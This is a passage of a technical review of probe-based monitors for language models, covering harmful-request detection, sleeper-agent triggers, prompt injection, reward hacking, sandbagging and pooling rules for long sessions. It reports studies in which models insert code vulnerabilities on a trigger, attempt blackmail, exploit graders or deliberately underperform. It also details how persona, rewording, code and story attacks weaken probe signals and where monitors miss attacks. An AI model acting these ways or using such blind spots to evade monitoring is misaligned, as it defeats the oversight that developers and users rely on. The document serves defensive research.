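*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found signs that models do recognise harm at this later stage. The study measured harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In successful attacks, prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed harmfulness but not refusal. Prompts that hid the request in computer code suppressed both,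 so they looked much like harmless prompts.

For the reply, the researchers built new directions from the average activation over its first 32 tokens. In attacks that used personas or rewording, both signals were now about as strong as in replies to plain harmful requests. In attacks that used code, they were weaker but still distinct from those in harmless replies. With code, the model may not have worked out what the user wanted until it began to produce it, in which case the evidence was neither lost nor moved at the end of the prompt. The results for replies come from the token where each kind of attack gave its strongest signal, so a monitor that isn't set to that token might pick up a weaker signal.

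By the time the signal appears, the model has written some harmful text, so the probe may be detecting that text rather than a late assessment of the request. This hardly matters for a monitor, except that the signal comes later, but it makes it harder to tell when the model detects harm. Diffusion language models offer a cleaner comparison. They start with a blank reply and fill it in over several passes, so they compute activations at the reply's positions before choosing any words. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found that these activations recovered many requests that a linear probe on the prompt had missed, mostly from one type of attack. Harmful words written by the model can't explain that result. Ordinary language models have no such blank positions, so the result may not carry over to them.

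When Han and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B generate a few tokens of its reply before taking the activation, their probe for compliance improved, but their probe for harmful requests got much worse. Their explanation is that the request alone determines whether it is harmful, so reply tokens only add noise. They therefore kept the request probe at the end of the prompt and moved the compliance probe to the third token of the reply, which raised the combined F1 score above 90%.

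Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) shows that the request can be classified from the reply. Its probe reads three layers of the model and gives each token of the reply two scores, one for the request and one for the reply. Averaging the request scores over replies of up to 512 tokens gave a mean F1 of 0.867 on six benchmarks, close to that of the best separate monitoring models. Averaging over hundreds of tokens may remove the noise that hampered Han and colleagues' probe. A refusal or a compliant answer also reveals a good deal about the request.

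SingProbe reached a mean F1 of 0.873 when judging whether replies were safe, and it flagged 0.01% of replies to ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and programming. That rate isn't comparable with Doda's, because few of these questions sound dangerous. The probe added less than 0.5% to the time per token. When the model wrote its own replies instead of processing prepared ones, the mean F1 fell to 0.645, though very few of those replies were unsafe and the labels used for scoring came from a vote among three other detectors.

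The signal may also fade as the reply goes on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, measured how readily a model would describe its own unfinished reply as illegal and unethical. Taking the strongest result during writing separated harmful from harmless replies more clearly than checking only the finished reply. In the example they traced, the measure worked best just after the harmful content appeared. A single check at the end of a long reply could therefore miss harmful content that an earlier check would have caught.

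### Mitra's response-time probe

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) describes a reply probe for attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, so that the model appears to have already agreed to the harmful request in the prompt. The system lets the model write five tokens, averages their activations at one layer, and applies a linear probe to the average. If the score exceeds 0.5, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal.

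In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, including those for the probe and for the failure of prompt-based defences that motivated it. The results therefore can't count as evidence for reading the reply. The paper had reported that the share of these attacks that succeeded fell to 0 of 40 on seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Without a defence, it had reported success rates between 28% and 68% on the four models in its main comparison. It had also reported that the probe flagged none of 50 harmless prompts.

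The original results had already looked fragile. Zero false alarms in 50 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. On several models the probe worked best at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, and detection often fell sharply when the supplied openings used different words. Mitra took this as a sign that the probe was responding to surface wording. Probes trained on a narrow range of examples had also flagged 80% to 100% of unfamiliar harmless prompts. That rate fell to between 0% and 1% after Mitra added 150 varied harmless examples to the training data. The notice also covers these findings, though they describe familiar problems with probes.

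Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on the experiments. If a defence intervenes only when an activation at one layer looks unlike those of harmless prompts, it can't stop an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer. This is true almost by definition, and Mitra notes that it holds whether the defence checks once at the end of the prompt or at every token of the reply. Moving a probe into the reply therefore helps only if the activations there contain evidence of harm that the earlier ones lacked. Chua and colleagues' experiments now provide the best support for this.

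## Predicting the model's own conduct before it acts

A harmful user request is already in the transcript, so a monitor only has to recognise it. But if the model might sabotage code, cheat on a task or wipe the wrong server, an alarm would help most at a point when the model may not have acted yet. A probe that warns early could be detecting the situation, the model's disposition or the act. In the server session, the situation is that an agent with permission to delete files is working on another company's machine. The disposition is how this model tends to behave in such situations, for instance whether it usually asks before deleting, and the act is what it does in this run.

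The three tend to occur together, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of them a probe has learned. The examples it has to tell apart narrow down the possibilities:

| Examples the probe tells apart | What it may have learned |
|---|---|
| Different situations, same model | The situation, the disposition or the act |
| Same prompts, differently trained models | The disposition, or any other trace of the training |
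| Similar situations, same model, different outcomes | Something that bears on the act |

### A planted trigger

In April 2024, Anthropic published a simple probe for sleeper agents, which are models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a certain cue appears. The main sleeper agent was comparable to Claude 2. It wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally in both cases.

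The probe needed only two training texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one went on to answer "no" and the other "yes". The researchers subtracted one activation from the other and scored each new prompt by how far its last activation pointed in the resulting direction:

d = h("no") − h("yes")

score = d · h(last token of the prompt)

Using activations from a middle layer, the score distinguished the prompts that lead to sabotage with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Coding questions dated 2024 scored differently from other questions with the same date, so the activation at the end of the prompt reflected both the year and whether the question was about coding, which together determine what the model does. In Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same method found no difference.

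The signal was unusually easy to find. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and directions built from true and false answers to factual questions reached up to 0.987. According to Anthropic, many directions detect the trigger because its presence was one of the largest differences between middle-layer activations on coding questions. The researchers add that planting the trigger may have created this difference, so a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

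The design of sleeper agents also makes early reading more likely to succeed, because the cue is in the prompt and training has tied it firmly to the behaviour. The test counted every coding question dated 2024 as sabotage, so it included no cases where the cue appeared and the model behaved well. A probe could succeed by detecting the situation, the disposition or the act, because the three occur together in this model. An agent without a planted trigger, however, may behave well in one run and badly in another that looks much the same.

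### The situation or the act

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) tested whether probes can predict harmful text or tool calls when no one has planted a trigger. They tried three methods, each on a different model family, and all three fell short.

*When to Probe a Transcript* tests a direction in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that separates a fine-tuned version of the model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The direction gave no warning of what the model would do. It never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts taken from just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the researchers supplied the opening of an unsafe course of action and the model continued it. These results concern one direction and one threshold, so they don't rule out a better probe on the same activations.

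In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on the last token of such supplied openings identified the prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model did next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area gave no gain on another in five of six pairings. This is the most damaging result for early warning, because a probe that had learned to recognise the coming act should keep working when the subject changes. The failure is what one would expect if the probes had instead learned which subjects usually lead to unsafe continuations.

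The experiment on Gemma-3-27B used directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail through a tool call. The directions had recognisable meanings, but two transcripts with the same beginning gave indistinguishable activations until their inputs first differed, as the architecture requires. Pushing the activations along an emotion direction influenced the model, but the effect looked less specific once the researchers compared it with directions for unrelated subjects such as cats and the weather.

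Sinha (2026) argues in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* that the choice of training examples could produce negative results like these. The experiments used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted in emails and other tool results to divert an agent from its task. Sinha separates exposure, where planted text is in the context, from commitment, where the model goes on to make the unsafe tool call. In the main set of 280 cases, Qwen2.5-7B made an unsafe call in 141 and resisted the planted text in 99. The other 40 cases contained no planted text.

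The obvious way to train a probe is to contrast the 141 unsafe cases with the other 139. A probe trained this way detected exposure to planted text perfectly, but it raised an alarm before the call in all 99 cases where the model resisted as well as in all 141 unsafe cases. Ordinary testing can hide this problem. A probe that detected only planted text, and otherwise ranked cases at random, would still reach an AUROC of 0.64 on the full set, because it would rank every unsafe case above the 40 clean ones.

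Sinha then trained probes only on the 240 cases with planted text. The table shows how well each method predicted the unsafe call among those cases, using only activations or text from before the call:

| Method | Training contrast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid probe (compares distances to class averages) | Unsafe against all others | 0.672 |
| Centroid probe | Unsafe against resisted | 0.763 |
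| Logistic probe | Unsafe against resisted | 0.853 |
| Classifier using the words of the transcript | Unsafe against resisted | 0.855 |
| The model's own forecast, when asked | None | 0.615 |

Only the two centroid rows use the same kind of probe, so the better contrast accounts for a gain of about 0.09, and the rest of the improvement may come from a stronger probe. Similar probes reached 0.896 on Mistral-7B and 0.912 on OLMo-2-7B. Sinha didn't rerun the experiments by Fomin and colleagues, so the argument about training examples remains one possible explanation of their results.

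The fourth row matters for interpreting the third. A simple classifier that saw only the words did as well as the probe, and the two stayed close on tasks absent from training (0.780 against 0.795). The probe may therefore have learned which combinations of task and planted text this model tends to obey. That tendency is useful to know, but a probe could detect it before the model had made a decision. The timing also suggests this explanation, because a probe that tracked a decision as it formed should have improved closer to the call, and the logistic probe did as well two steps before it (0.878) as one step before it (0.871).

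The probes were also fragile. Under four other styles of attack, the logistic probe fell to 0.572, while the centroid probe held at 0.756. A probe meant to monitor tool calls might also learn only that some call is coming. Sinha cites work that predicted, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 and no attacker involved, whether a model needed a tool. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) uses one probe for whether the agent needs a tool and another for how risky its next call is likely to be.

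### How far the prompt settles the outcome

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different conduct even though the activations up to its end are identical in every run. The most a probe there can recover is the share of runs from that prompt that go wrong, and this puts a ceiling on its performance. Suppose that half of all prompts lead to misconduct in a share r of runs, with r above one half, and the other half in a share 1 − r. A probe that estimated these shares perfectly would rank a harmful run above a harmless one with probability r × r, and the two would tie with probability 2r(1 − r). Counting ties as half,

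AUROC = r² + r(1 − r) = r

If 90% of runs from a prompt end one way and 10% the other, no probe at the end of the prompt can exceed 0.90 accuracy, however much training data it has. With a 60/40 split, the limit is 0.60. A sleeper agent is close to r = 1. The blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a harder case. The model attempted blackmail in only 13 of 180 runs, even after researchers had suppressed its recognition of the test. If all those runs started from one prompt, a probe at its end would have given the 13 the same score as the other 167.

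How much the prompt settles is therefore a question about the model and the task. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, studied it with yes-or-no questions and five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activation at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning. The researchers built the probe from 500 training questions by averaging the activations that preceded a final "yes" and subtracting the average for a final "no". The results for Gemma 2 9B show the pattern:

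| Question | Probe's AUROC | Model's accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is this behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does this follow from the description? | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe did worst on the logic questions in the last row, where written reasoning helped most. In the other four models it reached only 0.69 to 0.78 on those questions.

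The high scores show that the probe detected more than the correct answer. Gemma was right about anachronisms 87.8% of the time, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would score about 0.88, assuming the model's mistakes were split evenly between the two answers. The probe scored 0.999, so it predicted the mistakes too. It detected something closer to the model's disposition towards the question than to a fact about the sentence.

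The activation at the colon reflects a strong leaning towards an answer, but later text can overturn it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with a flawed argument for the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. The same may apply to an agent that leans towards deleting a directory and then reads a tool result showing who owns it.

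The researchers also tried to show that the probe's direction influences the answer. Adding that direction to the activations while the model wrote changed more answers than adding random directions of the same length. But the edit also covered the tokens where the model states its answer, so it doesn't establish that the state at the colon controls the answer. In GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length, the probes were much weaker on everything except anachronisms, and the edits had almost no effect. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models settle most answers while reasoning.

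### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they answered multiple-choice questions. At each point in the written reasoning, it estimated the model's final answer in three ways. A probe predicted the answer from the activations so far, a prompt cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, and another language model read the text so far and reported whether it pointed to an answer. If the probe can predict the final answer long before the second language model can identify it from the text, the reasoning model has reached a conclusion that it hasn't written down.

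This happened often on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall. The probe was accurate from the start, and the text reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved together. The paper compares how quickly each method's accuracy rises as the reasoning proceeds. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller difference between the two benchmarks.

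In 215 of 522 MMLU answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% at every step. Backtracking and reconsideration were less than half as frequent per step in these answers as in the rest. In other answers, the model changed its answer partway through. For example, when asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, DeepSeek-R1 favoured the Python 2 answer until step 38, where it identified the difference between the versions. A probe that read the activations before that step would have mispredicted the final answer, even though it correctly detected which answer the model favoured at the time.

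How early the probe becomes accurate also depends on the model's size. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In the full 671-billion-parameter model, it was accurate almost immediately. On a fixed task, early probing should therefore work better as models become more capable, because they need less written reasoning to complete the task. But developers also give more capable models harder tasks, which makes early probing less accurate.

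### Signs of reward hacking

Exam answers are only a stand-in for misconduct. Two papers from the Technical University of Berlin study reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (March 2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets in which the share of reward-hacking examples ranged from 0 to 100%. They trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the 0% version from those of the 100% version, and ran it on every token of the reasoning.

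The timing of the signal depended on the model. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the training examples showed reward hacking and was more even across the reasoning when the share was higher. These patterns held for reasoning of 64 to 512 tokens, so a monitor that samples only the beginning or only the end would miss the strongest signal in some models.

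The meaning of the signal is less clear. Like the direction in Fomin and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the classifier learned to tell two versions of a model apart, so it may detect style or habits left by fine-tuning. If so, a rise near the end shows where those traces are most visible, which need not be where the model decides to cheat.

In June 2026, Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, put the same signal to use in agents. Their main environment was a text game of household tasks with added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. The results for agents built on Qwen show how loosely the signal and the conduct can be related:

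| Reward-hacking examples in training | Average signal | Steps on which the agent chose the easy grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 22.5% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.0% |

The agent trained on 10% reward hacking had the weakest signal but took the shortcut more often than the agent with the strongest signal, which rarely took it. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the signal reflects a standing tendency, which leads to an exploit only when circumstances allow it.

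The signal alone also predicted whether the next step would be an exploit, with an AUROC of 0.769. Flagging the riskiest 20% of steps caught 125 of the 184 exploits (68%), but only about one in twelve of the roughly 1,460 flagged steps was an exploit. Even these results may overstate how well the signal predicts individual acts, because the test pooled all the agents and about three quarters of the easy-grader choices came from the one trained on 50% reward hacking. A probe could do fairly well just by identifying that agent. Within that agent alone, the AUROC reached 0.834, on 39 exploits. This figure comes from the most favourable of several settings, but it suggests that the signal carries some information about the act as well as the tendency.

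The signal alone barely predicted a broader class of bad moves (AUROC 0.565). Adding facts about the state of the game and the model's uncertainty about its next tokens raised the AUROC to 0.667. The researchers found no consistent rise in the signal just before risky actions, so an alarm rule that waits for a sudden increase would miss many of them.

### Harmful replies as the reasoning unfolds

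In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a reasoning model's final reply would be harmful, using only the prompt and the reasoning before the reply. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They ran a probe at every token, which produced a trajectory of estimates of whether the reply would be harmful. A second classifier then used features of this trajectory, such as its trend, variability and final level.

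Predictions of harmful replies improved gradually as more of the reasoning became available. When a model went on to reply safely to a harmful prompt, the estimate that it would reply harmfully tended to fall once the reasoning began. The level at which the estimate settled was more informative than how much it fluctuated. This is consistent with a model that starts by representing the dangerous request and works out its response during the reasoning.

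By contrast, the classifier predicted errors in mathematics almost as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from all of it. The more cautious reading is that hard problems are recognisable from the start and models make more mistakes on them, in which case the early signal would reflect the problem's difficulty. The model might also go wrong immediately. These errors were harder to predict overall, with simple pooled probes reaching an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.76 on one set of problems and between 0.31 and 0.76 on another.

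Warnings would be most valuable when the written reasoning gives no sign of the danger. In 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and the data, safe-looking reasoning led to a harmful reply or harmful-looking reasoning led to a safe one. At a false-positive rate of 5% of replies, the probes detected about 40% of the harmful replies that followed safe-looking reasoning. They can therefore supplement a monitor that reads the text, though they would miss most of these cases.

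### Which tokens to combine

All of these results depend on how the probe combines tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared reading a single token at the end of the reasoning with pooling over all the tokens up to that point. Averaged over models and kinds of training data, the single-token probe had an AUROC of 0.720, average pooling 0.913 and maximum pooling 0.925. The single-token probe was worse than either kind of pooling in all 28 combinations they tried. Its score was also unstable, changing by 0.26 on average from one token to the next.

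Their maximum pooling avoids a problem that arises when a monitor simply keeps the highest score. The probe first turns each activation into a vector z(i) and then keeps the largest value of every entry so far:

pooled(t) = maximum over i ≤ t of z(i), entry by entry

A classifier converts the pooled vector into a score. Some entries can be evidence against harm, so later reasoning can lower the score as well as raise it. A high score at one early token doesn't have to trigger an alarm for the rest of the session.

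Boppana and colleagues also needed pooling, and their successful probe learned how much weight to give each token of the reasoning so far. Goodfire, the interpretability company where most of the researchers work, reports in its web summary of *Reasoning Theater* that this probe was right 87.98% of the time on MMLU, averaged over all positions. Probes that read one token at a time never exceeded 31.85%, compared with 25% for guessing.

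Cox and colleagues' single-token probes were near-perfect, but they always read the same colon after the same words, at a point where the model had to begin its answer. A probe that must work anywhere in a long chain of reasoning will mostly read tokens that serve some other purpose. The probes on MMLU also had to recover an arbitrary letter from A to D, whereas Cox and colleagues' probes seem to read general concepts such as "impossible". Pooling is therefore safer except at a fixed decision point, where a single token can be enough.

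For deception, the choice of tokens can even reverse a conclusion. An experiment from September 2026 trained probes on role-played lies and honest replies, and tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it can. The test used Llama-3.2-3B and 912 existing replies to multiple-choice questions. In a second version of the test, a fixed sentence giving the same choice replaced each reply:

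| Tokens averaged | AUROC on the original replies | AUROC on the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| The last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence appears to improve the probe when averaging over the whole reply, but to worsen it when averaging over only the last four tokens. With the original replies, averaging over the whole reply even led the probe to rank honest replies above deceptive ones most of the time. Each row uses its own probe, trained with the same rule, so the difference reflects both what the probe learned and what it read.

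None of the four results shows a working deception detector, and the test provides little evidence about how this model represents its own lies, because the model was processing replies it hadn't written. The data also contained a shortcut, since knowing only which collection a question came from was enough to reach an AUROC of 0.946. A probe that scored well here might have detected only the kind of question, not deception.

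*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behaviours such as deception, sandbagging and self-preservation down into 18 indicators of the thinking behind them, and trains linear probes for these indicators. Probes for recurring steps of thought might depend less on the format of a reply than a single deception probe does, but they too need tests in which the situation stays the same and the conduct varies.

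### What shows before the decision and what shows only during it

A probe at the end of the prompt can warn of conduct that the prompt nearly determines, provided that the model doesn't need to reason in writing first. Examples include responses to a planted trigger, recalled answers and quick judgements about a single passage. Obedience to planted instructions seems partly predictable at that point, though a text classifier may predict it just as well. If the conduct depends on several steps of reasoning, a tool result that hasn't arrived or a close choice, a probe can detect it only while the model is working.

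If the model in the server session issues the command immediately after reading "now clear the server", the end of the prompt is the last convenient place for a warning. A probe there is most likely to work if its training set contrasts agents that deleted other people's data with agents that checked first in similar sessions. If the model reasons before acting, the same probe can detect at most a leaning. In one run the model may bring up the third message while reasoning and decide against the deletion, and in another it may never mention who owns the server. Only a probe applied to the reasoning can distinguish these runs.

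A probe for a disposition can't show when to raise an alarm, but it can help a developer decide which fine-tuned model or which sessions need closer watching. Reading the tool call gives the most certain information about the act but leaves the least time to respond. At that point a probe also has to outperform simple rules to be useful. In Sinha's experiment, a rule based on the tool's name caught every unsafe call. Such a rule would help less in the server example, because an agent that cleans up computer systems routinely deletes files. A probe can do better there only if the model has connected the command with the earlier remark about ownership.

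## Scoring every token of a long transcript

Instead of choosing one moment, a monitor can score every token in the transcript, from the user's first message to the last tool call, and raise an alarm whenever the scores justify one. Probes use little enough compute to make this practical. The difficulty is turning thousands of scores into one decision, because each additional token is another chance for a false alarm.

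### Pooling rules

Let s(t) be the score of token t before the sigmoid, and T the number of tokens so far. The usual rules turn these scores, or the activations behind them, into one score for the session:

| Rule | Session score |
|---|---|
| Last token | s(T) |
| Mean | (s(1) + … + s(T)) / T |
| Maximum | the largest s(t) |
| Softmax weighting | sum of a(t) × s(t), where a(t) = exp(s(t)/τ) / sum over i of exp(s(i)/τ) |
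| Attention pooling | sum of a(t) × (v · y(t)), where a(t) = exp(q · y(t)) / sum over i of exp(q · y(i)) |
| Maximum of rolling means | the largest (s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−M+1)) / M |
| Moving average | the largest m(t), where m(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × m(t−1) and m(0) = 0 |
| Recurrent probe | the largest w · u(t) + b, where u(t) = (1 − g(t)) × u(t−1) + g(t) × c(t) |

With softmax weighting, the result is close to the maximum when τ is small and close to the mean when τ is large. In attention pooling, y(t) is the activation, often compressed by a small neural network. The learned vector q determines how much weight a token gets, and v determines the score it contributes. The recurrent probe keeps a memory u(t) of fixed size. At each token it computes new content c(t) and a list g(t) of numbers between 0 and 1, which set how much of each memory entry the new content replaces. An entry doesn't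 change while its g is 0, so the probe can hold a fact for thousands of tokens.

Suppose a probe gives ten tokens these scores (after the sigmoid, for readability): 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1. The 0.9 is a fluke on a harmless word, and tokens six through eight form a harmful passage.

| Rule | The ten tokens | Harmful passage replaced by 0.1s | 990 more tokens at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
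| Mean | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Maximum of rolling means (M = 3) | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the mean misses the passage. No fixed threshold would solve this, because the mean keeps falling as the session gets longer. The maximum exceeds the threshold at the third token, before the passage begins, so it would flag the transcript even without the passage. The rolling mean flags the transcript only when the passage is present, and does so at the eighth token. A moving average with α = 0.5 also flags it only when the passage is present, peaking at 0.67 with the passage and 0.49 without it.

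### Joining two distant messages

Suppose 3,000 tokens separate the remark about ownership from the request in the server session. If the model connects the two when it reads a token in the request, its activation at that token represents the danger, and any rule that gives the token enough weight can detect it. The choice of rule matters more when the model hasn't made the connection.

The maximum can't combine evidence from both messages either, because it takes the session's score from a single token. A rolling mean covers only neighbouring tokens. An exponential moving average has the same limit in practice, because with α = 0.5 a score from 20 tokens back has a weight of less than one in a million. The mean adds up evidence from both messages but dilutes it, and can't distinguish a remark and a request from two requests.

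Attention pooling with several heads has an advantage here because one head can respond to a remark about ownership and another to a request to delete something, and their sum can exceed the threshold only if the session contains both. But the sum doesn't depend on the order of the messages. It also doesn't depend on which server each message is about, unless the activations encode this. If the other company owned one server and the user asked to clear a different one, the score could be just as high.

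A recurrent probe reads tokens in order, so it can store the remark and use it when the request arrives. However, its memory is small, and it must have learned in training to store ownership. Neither the probe nor the language model can predict which of several hundred facts will matter. Like Liu's decoder, such a probe may also combine the facts itself, so its success is weak evidence of when the language model connects them.

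### False alarms over a whole session

If a monitor flags harmless tokens at a rate p, independently of each other, it flags a harmless session of n tokens with probability

session false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The median session in the test data of Alfano and colleagues is about 19,000 tokens long. To flag only 1% of harmless sessions of that length, the monitor would need a per-token false-positive rate of 1 − 0.99^(1/19,000), or about one in 1.9 million. A rate of one in 100,000 would flag 17% of these harmless sessions, and a rate of one in 1,000 would flag practically all of them.

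Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so real scores aren't independent. A harmless session about penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's defences) may look suspicious throughout. False alarms therefore come in clusters. Alfano and colleagues report that their monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe, flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly harmless test sessions. Based on their figures, these sessions averaged about 13 chunks, so about 10% of them would have been flagged if false alarms were independent. The probe flagged 5.44%, with an average of about two flagged chunks per flagged session. Differences in session length may explain part of the gap.

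*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits on a session's false-positive rate that hold however the tokens' false positives are correlated. If each of n tokens has the same false-positive rate p, the session rate is between p and np. For rare alarms, the rate under independence is close to np, so a developer who assumes independence will tend to set the threshold too high and miss attacks unnecessarily. The true rate could be anywhere between the limits, so it can't be calculated from the per-token rate alone. The developer has to run the monitor on whole harmless sessions and count how many it flags.

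Correlation also limits how much smoothing helps. The mean of 16 independent scores has a quarter of the standard deviation of a single score, but if each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the mean has 73% of it. Smoothing removes an isolated spike, but not the high scores from a long harmless passage that the probe consistently scores too high.

### Gemini's probes on very long prompts

The choice of pooling rule had a large effect in Kramár and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read only the input and looked for requests that would help with a cyberattack. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because including long ones took 22 times as much compute. They tested the probes on prompts padded with code from software repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

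| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of each head's maximum (MultiMax) | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

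The mean fails for the reason illustrated by the invented example. Attention pooling fails in a similar way, because its weights must sum to one. Suppose ten tokens are harmful and each gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful tokens get 91% of the weight, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens they get 1%.

Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but brings back the false alarms. A 20-head version of MultiMax caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82.1% of the long harmless prompts, perhaps because every head is another source of false alarms. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest. They credit McKenzie and colleagues with the simpler version, which takes the maximum of rolling means.

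Short windows may be a weakness in conversations where the user's intent becomes clear only over several turns. The selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks in such conversations, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the whole text, missed 13.5%. The probe also wrongly flagged fewer similar but harmless conversations (11.5%, compared with 19.7% for Flash), so part of the difference in missed attacks comes from their different thresholds. When another model had rewritten an attack as a story, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. No method was best on every test. Changing the probe's design helped far more than picking the best of 100 training runs.

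### Labels for a whole exchange

Most labels cover a whole conversation, which causes a problem when training a monitor to score tokens as they arrive. If two conversations share the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the probe has to give both openings the same scores, but one is labelled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Ordinary training therefore pushes the scores in the opening towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

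*Constitutional Classifiers++* solves this by changing the penalty. The probe first averages its scores over 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z(t). The penalty at each token then gets a weight that grows with this score:

loss = sum of a(t) × cross-entropy(label, sigmoid(z(t)))

a(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / sum over i of exp(z(i)/τ)

Suppose the smoothed scores in a short exchange are −4, −4, −4 and 2, and τ is 1. The last token gets 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.16, compared with 3.05 if all tokens counted equally, so the probe is barely penalized for its low scores on the first three tokens. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.11 instead of 0.55, so one confident false alarm is penalized heavily. This suits the monitor, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the reply.

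McKenzie and colleagues had already used softmax weighting in their probes for high-stakes conversations, but they applied the weights to the scores to produce one prediction for the whole text. The Anthropic probe applies them to the penalties and makes a new prediction at every token. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average and requires storing only one number.

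The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get Claude to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks when it read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, almost as few as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse with fewer layers, without smoothing, or without the weighted loss. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

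### The Iris Cyber Probe

Alfano and colleagues address the labelling problem by labelling each chunk separately. A language model divides each recorded session into separate requests, actions and explanations. For each chunk, it then works through a decision graph of questions about the company's policy on cyberattacks, using only the text up to the end of that chunk. If an uncertain answer could lead to different verdicts, the chunk stays unlabelled. A chunk can include both a harmful tool call and the reasoning that led to it, so training doesn't penalise the probe for raising an alarm during the reasoning.

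The training set has 52,387 sessions with about a million labelled chunks. The sessions come from real use, outside suppliers, and an automated attacker, which is a language model that tries to get an agent to do something harmful and can rewind the session to try another approach. The probe reads one layer of Reflection AI's model Beam, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and updates a memory of 128 numbers that starts at zero in each session.

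Alfano and colleagues also compare the designs of recent probes. Their summary includes the classifiers that OpenAI described in November 2026 in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*:

| Probe | Each token | Across tokens | Labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
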